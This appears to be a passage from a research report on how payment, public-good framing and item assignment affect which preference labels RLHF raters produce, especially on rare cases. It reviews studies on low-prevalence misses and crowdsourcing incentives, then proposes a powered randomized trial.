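Whether a project needs these raters depends on why it asks people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers don't have time for. They can provide evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they can have the authority to decide because of whom they represent, whether or not their decision is correct.

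If raters stand in for the designers, a pool with unusual views is a drawback. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project mainly in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one criterion for choosing raters was agreement with the researchers at least 75% of the time. With such screening, payment and framing can change who applies but have less effect on whose views end up in the labels.

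When raters supply evidence, the question determines which raters a project needs. To find the correct dose of a medicine, it needs people who know about medicines, and a representative sample of the public would be a poor substitute. To find out whether the public considers a song lyric offensive, it needs that representative sample, because the question is about the public's views. Coyne adds that a project looking for harms needs a wide range of raters, even if their proportions don't match the population's, because some harms are hard to foresee for people who would never suffer them.

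The case for representation is strongest when the raters themselves have a say in the decision. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on a politically controversial question or refuse to answer. The raters then act like a small legislature, and their only claim to authority is that they are a random or representative sample of the people affected. The designers must also accept being bound by the result. A skeptic could object that people have no reason to accept decisions made by raters they never voted for. Coyne concedes that a lone rater has no authority over them, but relies on arguments from political philosophy that a randomly chosen group can have some.

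Neither a paid nor an unpaid pool meets this standard if people sign up on their own, because volunteers select themselves by interest and paid raters by how much they want the money. A project could instead invite people at random and pay those who accept, so that fewer refuse. Many might still refuse, since 63% of the Airbnb guests offered $25 for a review didn't write one.

A project that uses public-good framing may also make raters a promise it doesn't keep. A company that tells raters they are helping to decide how AI should behave implies that they have a say, and it would contradict this by dropping those who disagree with its staff. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch between public description and actual practice "misattribution" and warns that it can let developers appear to share responsibility they have kept.

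*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) suggests one way to avoid this. The Anthropic researchers mostly let their own raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They propose that an independent organization create a public dataset of preferences, with a wider range of people influencing how it collects and selects those preferences.

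A project that already has a lopsided pool can give more weight to underrepresented raters. If women make up 10% of the raters and half of the population, each woman's label needs nine times the weight of a man's. This weighting reduces precision to that of only 36 equally weighted raters for every 100 in the pool, according to the formula for the effective number of raters with weights in place of label counts. Weighting can correct only for traits the project has recorded, such as sex or age. It can't restore the moderate opinions of people who saw two answers and didn't care enough to vote.

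## Do they change whether a rare case is noticed?

A vote on a rare case helps only if the rater notices what makes the case unusual. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to take for a headache and mentions in passing that they are on blood thinners. One answer recommends aspirin, which could cause dangerous bleeding, and the other recommends paracetamol. A rater who overlooks the blood thinners may prefer the aspirin answer because it reads better. That vote would increase both the project's number of labels and the share that are on rare cases, even though the label is wrong.

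### Why people miss what they seldom see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search noisy images for tools in a mock baggage check. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

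People may miss even rarer targets much more often. In Airport Scanner, a phone game, players search X-rays of luggage for banned items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare items were different objects, so some of the gap could reflect how visible each one was. The figures still matter for preference labels, because rare prompts that together make up 2% of a queue may belong to hundreds of kinds, each with its own warning signs.

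People miss more cases when those cases are rare, even when they know what is at stake. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study that added test cases to the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, bringing the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancer was common. Other differences between a clinic and a laboratory may have contributed, but radiologists have good reason to care about a missed cancer. If that concern didn't prevent the extra misses, a sentence about the public good seems unlikely to prevent them among raters.

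Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a rater has to say whether each case is rare or ordinary and wants to be right as often as possible. If s is the rare share of the queue, the rater should call a case rare when

(chance of seeing this evidence in a rare case) / (chance of seeing it in an ordinary case) > (1 − s) / s

The threshold is 1 when half of the cases are rare, 9 when a tenth are and 99 when a hundredth are. The standard model of such judgments assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of case. Under that model, suppose a rater misses 7% of rare cases and labels 7% of common cases as rare when half of the cases are rare. Using these thresholds, the same rater would miss about 23% of rare cases when a tenth are rare and 53% when a hundredth are. Paying raters for each correct answer can therefore encourage them to miss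 rare cases.

Motive can affect how bad a rater considers a miss compared with a false alarm. If the rater treats a miss as k times as bad, the threshold falls to (1 − s)/(k·s). With k = 10 and a rare share of 1%, the same rater would miss about 24% of rare cases instead of 53%. A bonus for finding rare cases could raise k, as could concern for the people a miss would hurt. But neither helps if the rater never looks at the detail that identifies the rare case. When targets are rare, people also stop searching sooner and are less likely to look towards things that resemble the target.

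### Raters who don't know the odds

Raters can adjust to how common a case is only after they learn how common it is. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. At first, half of the images showed blast cells, and then the share dropped to 20% without warning. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call a cell a blast. Without feedback, the drop had little or no effect. Professionals showed the same pattern as novices, but with a smaller effect of rarity.

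In some tasks without feedback, people label too many cases as the rare kind rather than too few. In an earlier experiment, people began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became scarce. Preference labeling often has no feedback and no clear standard, so raters may likewise treat too many ordinary prompts as special.

Yet feedback can have a lasting effect. Twelve of the novices got feedback in the first half of the experiment but not in the second. They stayed just as reluctant to call cells blasts after the feedback stopped, even when half of the cells were blasts again. Raters who train on scored test questions could likewise stay cautious when nobody is scoring their labels.

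### Blood cells on a labeling app

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested such feedback on people labeling for prize money. They recruited 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which the app revealed after each response. Users were ranked by their accuracy on those images, and prizes ran from $30 for first place to $1 for eighth to twelfth.

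Blast cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. They also made up 20% of the feedback images for some users, but 50% for others. Individual users in the 20% group missed 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. Those in the 50% group missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues present balanced feedback as a way to correct a bias in judgment, but it also changed how users could win prizes. A user who called every cell normal would have scored 80% on the first set of feedback images but only 50% on the second, balanced set. Finding blasts was therefore worth more in the contest when feedback was balanced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of money.

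Asking more people helped, but the group still missed many blasts. With 20% feedback and yes-or-no answers, the majority among nine users missed 28% of them, and an image classifier trained on the group's labels missed 24%. Under harsher conditions, voting can increase the share missed. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. The students missed 51% of the blasts on average, and majorities of seven missed more. This can happen when each rater is more likely to miss a rare case than to notice it. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing it, a majority of seven independent raters will notice it only 29% of the time.

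Asking raters for a probability keeps some of the information that a majority vote discards. In one set of averaged estimates from the 20% feedback group, about three quarters of the cells that the crowd rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts were blasts. The researchers used the images with known answers to work out how far to raise such estimates. After that correction, the crowd missed about 9% of the blasts and mistook about 3% of the other cells for blasts. A labeling project could ask raters how sure they are that one answer is better, but it would need rare cases with known right answers to make the same correction.

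### Looking for planets, for pay and for nothing

The closest comparison of volunteers with paid workers comes from astronomy. Planet Hunters is a Zooniverse project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. The Kepler space telescope measured each star's brightness about every half hour, and volunteers see roughly 35 days of measurements as a curve. The curve dips when a planet passes in front of its star, which is called a transit. A planet like Jupiter would block about 1% of the Sun's light and one like Earth only 0.01%, so noise can easily hide a dip.

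In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to search 1,000 curves that volunteers had already searched. Of these, 250 had up to six simulated transits each and 750 had no known transits. Workers drew a box around every dip they thought was a transit. The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to pay of 3.3 cents per curve, 2 cents per mark or 8 cents per minute. Pay did not depend on accuracy. Workers could stop when they liked, up to a limit of one hour or 200 curves.

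Precision is the fraction of a person's marks that are real transits, and recall is the fraction of real transits that the person marks. Someone who makes ten marks, six of them on real transits, and misses six other transits has a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%.

| | Precision | Recall | Seconds per curve | Marks per curve | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 65.6% | 51.8% | about 50 | 1.25 | none |
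| Paid per curve | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21 | 1.38 | $5.58 |
| Paid per mark | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28 | 1.90 | $4.80 |
| Paid per minute | 71.3% | 49.7% | 35 | 1.35 | $4.80 |

The volunteers' time isn't comparable with the others, because their website asked some of them additional questions.

Workers paid per curve earn more by moving on quickly, and they were the fastest and missed the most transits. They did especially badly on the hardest quarter of the difficulty range, where the dips were barely deeper than the noise. Their recall there was significantly lower than that of volunteers or workers paid per mark. Payment per curve is the scheme most like payment per label, and it would put at risk the rare cases whose only sign is a small detail in a long prompt.

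Paying per mark rewards workers for every box they draw, whether or not it marks a real transit. In a pilot that paid 4.5 cents per mark, workers earned about $11 an hour on average, and some earned over $30. After the researchers cut the rate, workers paid per mark still made about 40% more marks per curve than those paid by the minute. Some may have marked dips they didn't believe in, but Mao and colleagues suggest that the pay could also lead honest workers to "see" more transits when the curve was ambiguous. The extra marks helped with faint transits, but workers paid by the minute had the best recall on easier curves.

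Paying workers by the minute removes the reward for rushing and for marking. Workers paid this way spent over 60% longer on each curve than those paid per curve, and they had the highest precision overall. Their precision was significantly higher than that of workers paid per mark at every level of difficulty.

The table probably understates the number of false finds, because its precision figures seem to cover only the curves with simulated transits. If all 250 of those curves had the maximum of six transits, the full set of 1,000 would average 1.5 transits per curve. Workers paid per mark found 48.5% of the transits, or at most 0.73 per curve, but made 1.90 marks per curve. If they saw curves with and without simulated transits in the same proportion as the full set, their precision on that set was at most 38%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 49% for pay per curve, 55% for pay per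 minute and 62% for volunteers. By this estimate, pay per mark looks much worse than it does in the table.

Precision falls further as targets become rarer. A rater who flags 80% of rare cases and 5% of ordinary ones has a precision of 94% if half the queue is rare, but only 25% if 2% of it is. Even if raters under each scheme kept the same habits in a project with few rare cases, a far larger share of their flags would be false.

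Paying per curve cost 3.3 cents a curve and paying per minute cost 4.6 cents, and each transit found cost about 28% more under pay per minute. A project that can't afford to label all its curves would therefore find more transits by paying per curve. There is more reason to pay per minute when the set of rare cases is small and fixed, because the project can't replace the ones that workers miss.

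### Were the volunteers better at hard cases?

The volunteers' precision and recall fell less than the paid workers' as the dips became harder to see. On the easiest curves, volunteers were less precise than workers paid per curve or per minute, but on the hardest curves they were more precise than workers paid per curve or per mark. We might expect this if people who care about the result try harder when a case is difficult.

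We might also expect this result because the groups differed in experience. Planet Hunters has many one-time visitors, but its regulars include keen amateur astronomers, some of whom write their own analysis software. The paid workers had only a short tutorial. The researchers randomly assigned workers to the three pay schemes but couldn't randomly assign anyone to volunteer, and the two groups used somewhat different interfaces. The comparison shows that ordinary paid workers can come close to volunteers on such a task, but not what either group would have done with a different reason for working.

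Apart from the payment schemes, the paid workers also had an incentive to avoid having their work rejected. Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject work, and rejections can shut a worker out of other jobs. In an exit survey, a sizeable proportion said they had stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared rejection, while others seemed to care about giving the researchers good data. Without the fear of rejection, the workers paid per curve might have rushed even more.

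### One sentence about machine learning

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, tested how a public-good message affects the accuracy of unpaid volunteers. They emailed 3,300 Zooniverse users about a project that used herders' photographs of grazing land in northern Kenya. Volunteers answered six questions about each photograph, such as whether it showed trees, shrubs or animals.

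A third of the users got a plain invitation. Another third got the same email with one more sentence: "Your contributions will help the advancement of crowd science and machine-learning algorithms!" The last third got a different additional sentence, which said that volunteers would replace paid student assistants and save the researchers time. The project's web pages repeated the same themes. 197 people took part.

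| | Participants | Classifications with every answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain invitation | 61 | 35% |
| Message about machine learning | 72 | 49% |
| Message about saving the researchers work | 64 | 45% |

The difference between the machine-learning message and the plain invitation was significant (p = 0.03), but the difference for the other message was not (p = 0.155). People who got either message classified fewer images each than people who got the plain invitation, who classified more than twice as many as those who read about saving the researchers work. After adjusting for accuracy, Lyons and Zhang found no significant difference in output between the three groups. They estimate that with 260 people per group, the plain invitation would have produced significantly higher output than the message about saving work.

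The message may have made people more careful, or it may have attracted more careful people. Everyone read it before deciding whether to take part, and the researchers couldn't observe those who declined. Suppose careful volunteers get every answer right on 60% of photographs and hasty ones on 20%. If the share of classifications from careful volunteers rose from 37.5% to 72.5%, accuracy would rise from 35% to 49% even if nobody changed how they worked. The groups were of similar size, but they could still have contained different kinds of people. To isolate the message's effect on effort, the researchers would have had to recruit everyone with the same email and show the message afterwards.

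A survey on the project pages gave some signs of such sorting. Those who got the plain invitation reported spending more time on Zooniverse than those who read about saving work, and they were more likely to say they took part because of their skills. But fewer than half of each group answered the survey. Output also varied more from person to person after the plain invitation. In a group of 61, a few people who clicked quickly through many photographs could explain much of the difference in volume and accuracy.

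Lyons and Zhang scored an answer as right or wrong only where they agreed with each other and, on questions about vegetation, with the herder who took the photograph. This left out the ambiguous images, where extra care might matter most. They also didn't report accuracy on unusual photographs separately, so their results don't show whether a volunteer who slows down is more likely to notice a single antelope in the grass or just makes fewer mistakes about shrubs.

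### Clearer rules and bigger prizes

Better instructions may be a more direct remedy. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge from photographs whether building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. People with detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with less complete rules and 74.9% for those with only a general standard. A £3 accuracy bonus on top of the £4.50 payment made much less difference. People offered the bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for those who weren't.

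The comparison favours the detailed rules because one of the researchers used those rules to decide the right answers. One rule required ramps to have a handrail, so someone with only the general standard could sensibly accept a ramp without one and be marked wrong. Half of the entrances were accessible, so neither answer was rare, and the paper gives no separate error rate for unusual entrances.

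The legal theory behind the experiment suggests why rules may help less with rare cases. Laux and colleagues explain that detailed rules are worth writing for situations that are common and similar, while a general standard may suit rare and varied ones. A rule about blood thinners would help with the headache question. But nobody can write a rule for a danger they haven't thought of, and raters working through a checklist may stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

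Paying more for rare finds has a modest effect at best. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people searched for three objects at once. Half of the images contained one of the objects, which was the common one in 70% of those images, the middle one in 20% and the rare one in 10%. Quick, correct answers earned entries in a £25 lottery. One group of 36 people earned one point for finding the common object, two for the middle one and seven for the rare one. Another group of 36 earned two points for finding any of the three.

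With the higher reward, people missed fewer of the rare objects and found them faster, but they still did worse on them than on the common object. If people had cared only about expected points, the reward should have removed the difference, since 10% of seven points equals 70% of one point. The comparison between the two groups was exploratory and came from separate experiments. Earlier studies of rewards had conflicting results. In one study where rewards did restore the detection of rare targets, people lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm, which fits the formula with k. That penalty is hard to copy in preference labeling, because the project has to know which rare cases a rater missed.

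### Planting rare cases in the queue

Adding known examples of the target to the queue has worked better than many other remedies. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several that failed, including delays before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-shaped figures. Only a tenth of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after each one. In another, they put 50 extra images, half with a T, in a single block halfway through.

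Both versions led students to find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary images, without more false alarms. Students also took longer to decide that an image had no T, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8. They received course credit in every condition, so a change in pay can't explain the improvement. Further experiments suggested that the planted images worked because they made the target seem more common, not because of the feedback alone.

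Planting cases with known answers, as in the sentinel tasks Yin and colleagues proposed, might therefore help raters notice rare cases even without the bonus those tasks pay for correct answers. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into images of real luggage. But when Becker and colleagues asked students to look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted images. Planting questions about dangerous drug combinations might help raters catch the aspirin answer, but would probably do little to help them notice a missed legal deadline in a question about rent.

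## A trial with raters of model outputs that would answer the question

A literature search up to December 2026 found no experiment that varies framing or payment for preference labels and reports which kinds of items people labeled. Outsiders also can't see from company records which prompts people labeled under past pay schemes. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

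A few experiments come close to such a trial. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 workers on Prolific compared pairs of answers and earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got the check questions right. The researchers picked every item, so the bonus couldn't change the mix of items they labeled. The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists a trial with about 3,000 people that randomizes base pay and bonuses for a set of tasks, one of which is data labeling. That trial is mostly about whether participants use AI to do the work, and its plan doesn't mention a public-good message or kinds of items.

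In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024) asked 6,325 crowd workers to share their Amazon purchase histories, and tested whether a bonus or a message explaining why the data would be useful made them more likely to agree. Among people who weren't shown their data first, a 50-cent bonus raised the share who agreed from 76.5% to 83.0%, while the message made no detectable difference. But each person made a single yes-or-no decision, so the experiment couldn't measure whether either one changes the mix of cases a rater labels.

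The best evidence on which kinds of work people contribute comes from photographs. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied Unsplash, a site where people share photos for free reuse. In 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of these photos for training commercial AI. Compared with other contributors, those whose photos were in the release were more likely to leave, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer photos per month. New photos from the affected group were also about 30% less novel, mainly because of who kept uploading. Volunteers may therefore withhold unusual work when a company stands to profit, though many of these contributors were professionals with a livelihood to protect, and Unsplash did not randomize the release.

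The trial described below is a new proposal. Nobody has run it, and its prices and quantities are illustrative.

### Which prompts count as rare

Before recruiting anyone, the organizers would sort a large log of real prompts into kinds by subject and task, and publish the list. A kind is rare if it makes up less than 0.2% of the log. Suppose 100 kinds meet that definition and together make up 10% of the prompts. An ordinary adult should be able to judge all of them with some care, as with questions about beekeeping or an unusual tenancy. The trial would then provide little evidence about prompts that need a cardiologist or a Bodo speaker, but without this restriction, a low share of labels on rare prompts might only mean that raters couldn't understand them.

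Raters with free choice pick a prompt from a menu of ten, one of which is rare, compare two answers to it, and then get a new menu. Raters with assigned items get prompts drawn at random from a pool that is 10% rare, and they can't skip. Raters in both groups can stop at any time. Someone who picks from the menus at random also gives 10% of their labels to rare prompts, so a different share under free choice reflects what raters prefer. The order of each menu has to be random because position may affect what raters pick. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project that labeled Icelandic blog comments, participation fell for tasks later in the sequence.

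### Eight groups

The core of the trial has eight groups, one for each combination of framing (public-good or none), payment (per label or per hour), and item selection (free choice or assigned).

The two pay schemes should give the same expected earnings. People paid per item tend to work faster, as Mao and colleagues' planet hunters did, so a pilot has to measure raters' speed under each scheme. If raters paid per label finish 40 an hour, 30 cents a label gives them $12 an hour, and the other groups get an hourly wage of $12. Hourly pay would stop after a few idle minutes.

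All raters should answer the same advertisement and learn their conditions only after they sign up, which avoids the sorting that Lyons and Zhang couldn't rule out. The people running a project would also want to know whom each offer attracts, but finding out takes a second experiment with different advertisements.

The message has to describe a public benefit. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), based on tests with eBay users and staff, points out that "your feedback will help improve the model" promises a benefit to the company, not to the user. A better message would be that the organizers will publish the labels for anyone to use. It shouldn't mention rare prompts, because that would repeat the Biome trial's mistake of telling one group what to look for. The organizers would publish the labels from every group and say so in every consent form, but only the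 framing groups would see the message, at the start and again above the prompts.

Many raters may ignore the public-good framing. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), people decided whether to accept offers of money in a bargaining game, and some were told that their decisions would train an AI. Most people who could read the details chose not to, and they played like people who knew nothing about the AI. Those who did read the details rejected more unfair offers. The trial should therefore ask raters afterwards what the labels were for. It should still count everyone in their original group, because dropping inattentive raters only from the framing groups would make those groups look more careful than the rest.

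### Donation, marker and bonus

Four more groups, all with free choice, would separate money from information.

| Added group | Pay | What differs | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | $12 an hour | 5 cents per label goes to a children's hospital | Hourly pay, no framing |
| Marker | 30 cents per label | A tag on rare prompts states that few people have labeled this kind | Pay per label, no framing |
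| Marker and framing | 30 cents per label | The same tag, plus the public-good message | Marker |
| Rarity bonus | 28 cents per common label, 48 per rare one | The same tag, plus the price | Marker |

As in the hospital variation on the Biome trial, raters can't tell from the donation which prompts the project needs, so any rise in the rare share would have to come from the donation itself.

The bonus group needs the tag because a bonus reveals which prompts are rare. Without the marker group, nobody could tell whether raters responded to the extra 20 cents or to learning that the prompts were scarce. If the rare share is 10%, the bonus scheme costs an average of 30 cents per label, the same as the other two. If the share rose to 20%, the average would be 32 cents.

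### What each view predicts

| View | Main comparison | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-good framing draws effort to rare cases | Framing against none, under free choice | A higher rare share with framing, especially with the marker | The marker works just as well without the message |
| Well-aimed payment does as much | Rarity bonus against marker and framing | A rare share at least about as high with the bonus | A clearly lower share with the bonus, or careless rare labels |
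| Item assignment matters more than motive | Effects of framing and pay under free choice against the same effects under assignment | Sizeable effects on the rare share under free choice and almost none under assignment | Motive changes how soon assigned raters quit, or how well they judge rare prompts |

The trial would show that payment "does as much" only if the data rule out a meaningful shortfall. The organizers could set 3 percentage points in advance as the largest acceptable shortfall, then check whether the whole 95% confidence interval for the shortfall lies below that limit.

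The trial's design partly guarantees the prediction about assignment, because assigned raters can't skip prompts. The trial would still need to test whether paid raters leave sooner after a run of odd prompts, and whether framing makes anyone read those prompts more carefully. If motive affects neither, a project that controls which prompts its raters see can ignore motive.

The core groups also test two claims about flat payment per label. If rare prompts take longer, payment per label should produce a lower rare share than hourly pay under free choice, because raters earn less per hour on slow items. If payment per label crowds out the wish to help, framing should have a smaller effect on raters paid per label than on those paid hourly. Both schemes pay raters, so the trial can't show how payment affects unpaid volunteers. Testing that would require a thirteenth group, recruited without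 pay, and its members would differ from the others in more than their pay.

### Five outcomes

The trial should measure volume as the number of labels per rater, and also report labels per dollar. It should then report the number of rare-case labels and their share of all labels.

Counting the distinct rare kinds that each group labels requires a minimum number of labels per kind, because with some 1,900 rare labels per group, nearly all of the 100 kinds would get at least one. A stricter count could include only kinds with ten or more labels from at least five people. Larger collections also tend to cover more kinds because of their size, so a fair comparison would draw the same number of labels at random from each group.

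Raters can choose only listed cases from a menu. To test whether public-good framing also brings in rare cases that nobody has listed, the trial could ask every rater to finish by writing one prompt about something the menus lacked. Peukert and colleagues measured each new photo's novelty by comparing its text description with those of existing photos, and the same approach would work for prompts.

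Raters with free choice may pick only the rare prompts they find easy, which would make their group look more accurate on rare items than it is. To allow a fair comparison, after the main task every rater should judge the same ten rare prompts, each with one answer that misses a crucial detail, like the aspirin answer for someone on blood thinners. Specialists would have to write these prompts and answers. The golden-questions experiment chose check questions for which a reward model's confidence in its judgment of the pair exceeded 99.99%, but that method would be least reliable for rare prompts.

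The last outcome is how well a model trained on each group's labels does on rare cases. A study of wildlife photographs provides a method.

### What biased data does to a model

Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *DivShift*, took about 7.3 million plant photos from iNaturalist, covering 7,607 species along the west coast of North America. They split the photos to reflect known habits of volunteers, such as staying near towns. For each split, they trained one model on each part and tested it on held-out photos from both parts. They compared any loss of accuracy with how much the mix of species differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

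One split separated observations made during the City Nature Challenge, an annual spring event that urges people to record as many species as they can, from those made during the rest of the year. The challenge supplied less than 6% of the observations but more than half of the species. An incentive for variety evidently changed what people photographed. The table shows how often the models recognized rare species, averaged over those species.

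| Trained on | Tested on challenge photos | Tested on other photos |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge photos | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Other photos | 18.6% | 22.7% |

The model trained on the challenge photos did worse on rare species, even when tested on photos from the challenge. Sierra and colleagues attribute this to too many species with too few photos of each, about 62 per species compared with 589 in the rest of the data. An incentive can therefore broaden a collection without making a model trained on it good at rare cases. The other set was also far larger, and size alone could explain the gap. For preference labels, the organizers should train one reward model on everything a group produced, to see what a project gets for its money, and another on an equal number of labels from each group, to see whether the mix itself is better.

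The trial should test every reward model on the same prompts, both rare and common, with labels from a separate panel. Testing each model on the other groups' labels too would show whether framing changes how raters judge outputs as well as which prompts they choose to label. If two groups labeled a similar mix of prompts but a model trained on one group's labels predicted the other's poorly, the two groups probably judged by different standards.

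This outcome can detect only large effects. Suppose framing raises the rare share of 19,100 labels from 10% to 13%, or from 1,910 labels to 2,483. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a reward model that was 10 points short of its best possible accuracy on rare prompts would be 8.8 points short with the added labels. Detecting that 1.2-point gain reliably would take more than 5,000 rare test prompts, even if the two models disagreed on only a tenth of them.

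### How many raters

To detect a rise in the rare share from 10% to 13%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

independent labels. But labels from the same person aren't independent, since someone who picks one odd prompt is likely to pick another. If each rater gives m labels and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so each group needs about 19,100 labels from 382 raters.

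| Labels per rater | Correlation | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 4,960 | 496 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 19,100 | 382 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 36,800 | 368 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 6,110 | 122 |

Extra labels from the same raters add little information. If the correlation between one rater's labels is 0.2, the requirement stays at 354 raters or more, however many labels each rater gives. Ten labels each would be better if the rare share were the only outcome, but training the reward models takes more data, and raters may take a while to tire of easy prompts. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, so the pilot should measure it.

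The trial needs 4,584 raters, in twelve groups of 382. If hourly raters manage 25 labels an hour, it costs about $87,000 in pay and donations, before platform fees, the check questions and the test panel. The main test of framing can combine raters from both pay schemes, which doubles the number on each side and lets the trial detect a difference of 2.1 points. Testing whether payment weakens the effect of framing is harder because it compares two differences, and the trial would detect only a gap of about 4.2 points or more. The organizers should register all these tests in advance, which the Biome trial did not do for its analysis of rare species.

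### Keeping one enthusiast from deciding the result

These calculations assume that every rater gives 50 labels, but in practice the number will vary. If it had a standard deviation of 25, each group would need about 471 raters. Capping the number of labels per rater limits this variation. *EgoNormia* (2025), which paid people 40 cents to judge behavior in short videos, capped each person at 200, and its 90 annotators averaged 34. In the proposed trial, a cap of 100 labels would limit any rater to about 0.5% of their group's total. A rater who picked only rare prompts would then raise the group's share of rare prompts by less than half a percentage point.

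However, a cap prevents the trial from measuring how much the keenest raters would do, so the organizers could let them continue past 100 labels and report the extra labels separately. Those labels might be valuable. In DivShift, models trained on photos from people with more than 1,000 verified observations were better at rare species than models trained on photos from people with fewer than 50, even when tested on the casual users' photos (11.1% against 8.7%). But the keen users had also supplied more than twice as many observations, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from skill.

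The organizers should report the share of all labels that are on rare cases, which describes the data the project would own, and the average of the raters' individual shares, which describes how a typical rater behaves. In the earlier example of 99 ordinary raters and one enthusiast, these are 16% and 2.3%. To test whether chance explains a difference between groups, the organizers can randomly reassign raters to the groups thousands of times, keeping each rater's labels together, and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

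### What reweighting can repair

If a smaller share of a project's labels are on rare cases than the team wants, the team can give those labels more weight in training. For example, if 20 of 1,000 labels are on rare cases and the team wants them to count for 10% of the total weight, each rare label gets a weight of 5 and each common one a weight of about 0.92.

This restores the proportions, but the project still has only 20 rare labels, and an error in any of them now counts five times. If the 20 labels cover 12 of the 100 rare kinds, reweighting gives those 12 more influence but does nothing for the other 88, which have no labels to reweight.

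Discarding common items has a similar limit. Sierra and colleagues also trained a model on a balanced set with at most 300 photos of each species, which removed more than half of the photos. Recognition of rare species rose from 24.7% to 26.6%, but recognition of common species fell from 70.9% to 55.0%.

In the trial, reweighting is more useful for explaining any advantage the bonus group has on rare prompts. The organizers could reweight the labels so that rare cases make up the same share of every group's data, then retrain the reward models. If the advantage disappeared, it came from the share of rare labels, and any project could get it by reweighting, without paying a bonus. If the advantage remained, the bonus had probably brought in more rare labels, a wider range of them or better ones.

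### A cheaper first step

Before spending $87,000, the organizers could ask raters which tasks they would choose. Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, did this on Drafty, a public table of computer science professors that anyone can edit. They analyzed answers from 121 people, some ordinary visitors and others workers hired through Prolific. Each person chose 20 times between two imaginary tasks that differed in eight respects, including pay, length, difficulty, who was asking and whether the work might help others.

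Wallace and colleagues used the choices to calculate a score for each feature. Pay mattered most to the paid workers, while the unpaid visitors cared most about whether a task seemed interesting, ethical or helpful. Both groups disliked requests from for-profit companies, which is a problem for an AI company that wants to use public-good framing.

The scores can also be used to express each feature's value in pay. For unpaid visitors, shortening a task from 30 minutes to 15 raised its score by 4.5, and cutting the pay from $12 an hour to $8 lowered it by 3.8. The shorter task was therefore worth $4 × 4.5/3.8, or about $4.74 an hour. A version of the survey for preference labels could include a tag such as "few people have labeled this kind of prompt". If raters would accept $2 an hour less for tasks with that tag, which is 5 cents less per label at 40 labels an hour, a rarity bonus might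 be unnecessary. If they wanted $4 an hour more, the bonus would have to be at least 10 cents per label. The survey took 19 minutes on average, so 400 raters at $12 an hour would cost about $1,500.

Hypothetical choices can give badly wrong estimates of how money affects behavior. Berke and colleagues asked people who had refused to share their data whether they would do so for a bonus. Their answers implied that an extra dollar would raise sharing by 3 or 4 percentage points, but the real offers implied 22 to 24. Part of that sixfold gap may come from the order of the questions, since people who have just refused may want to seem consistent. A survey could also overstate kindness, because respondents give up nothing by saying they would choose the helpful task.

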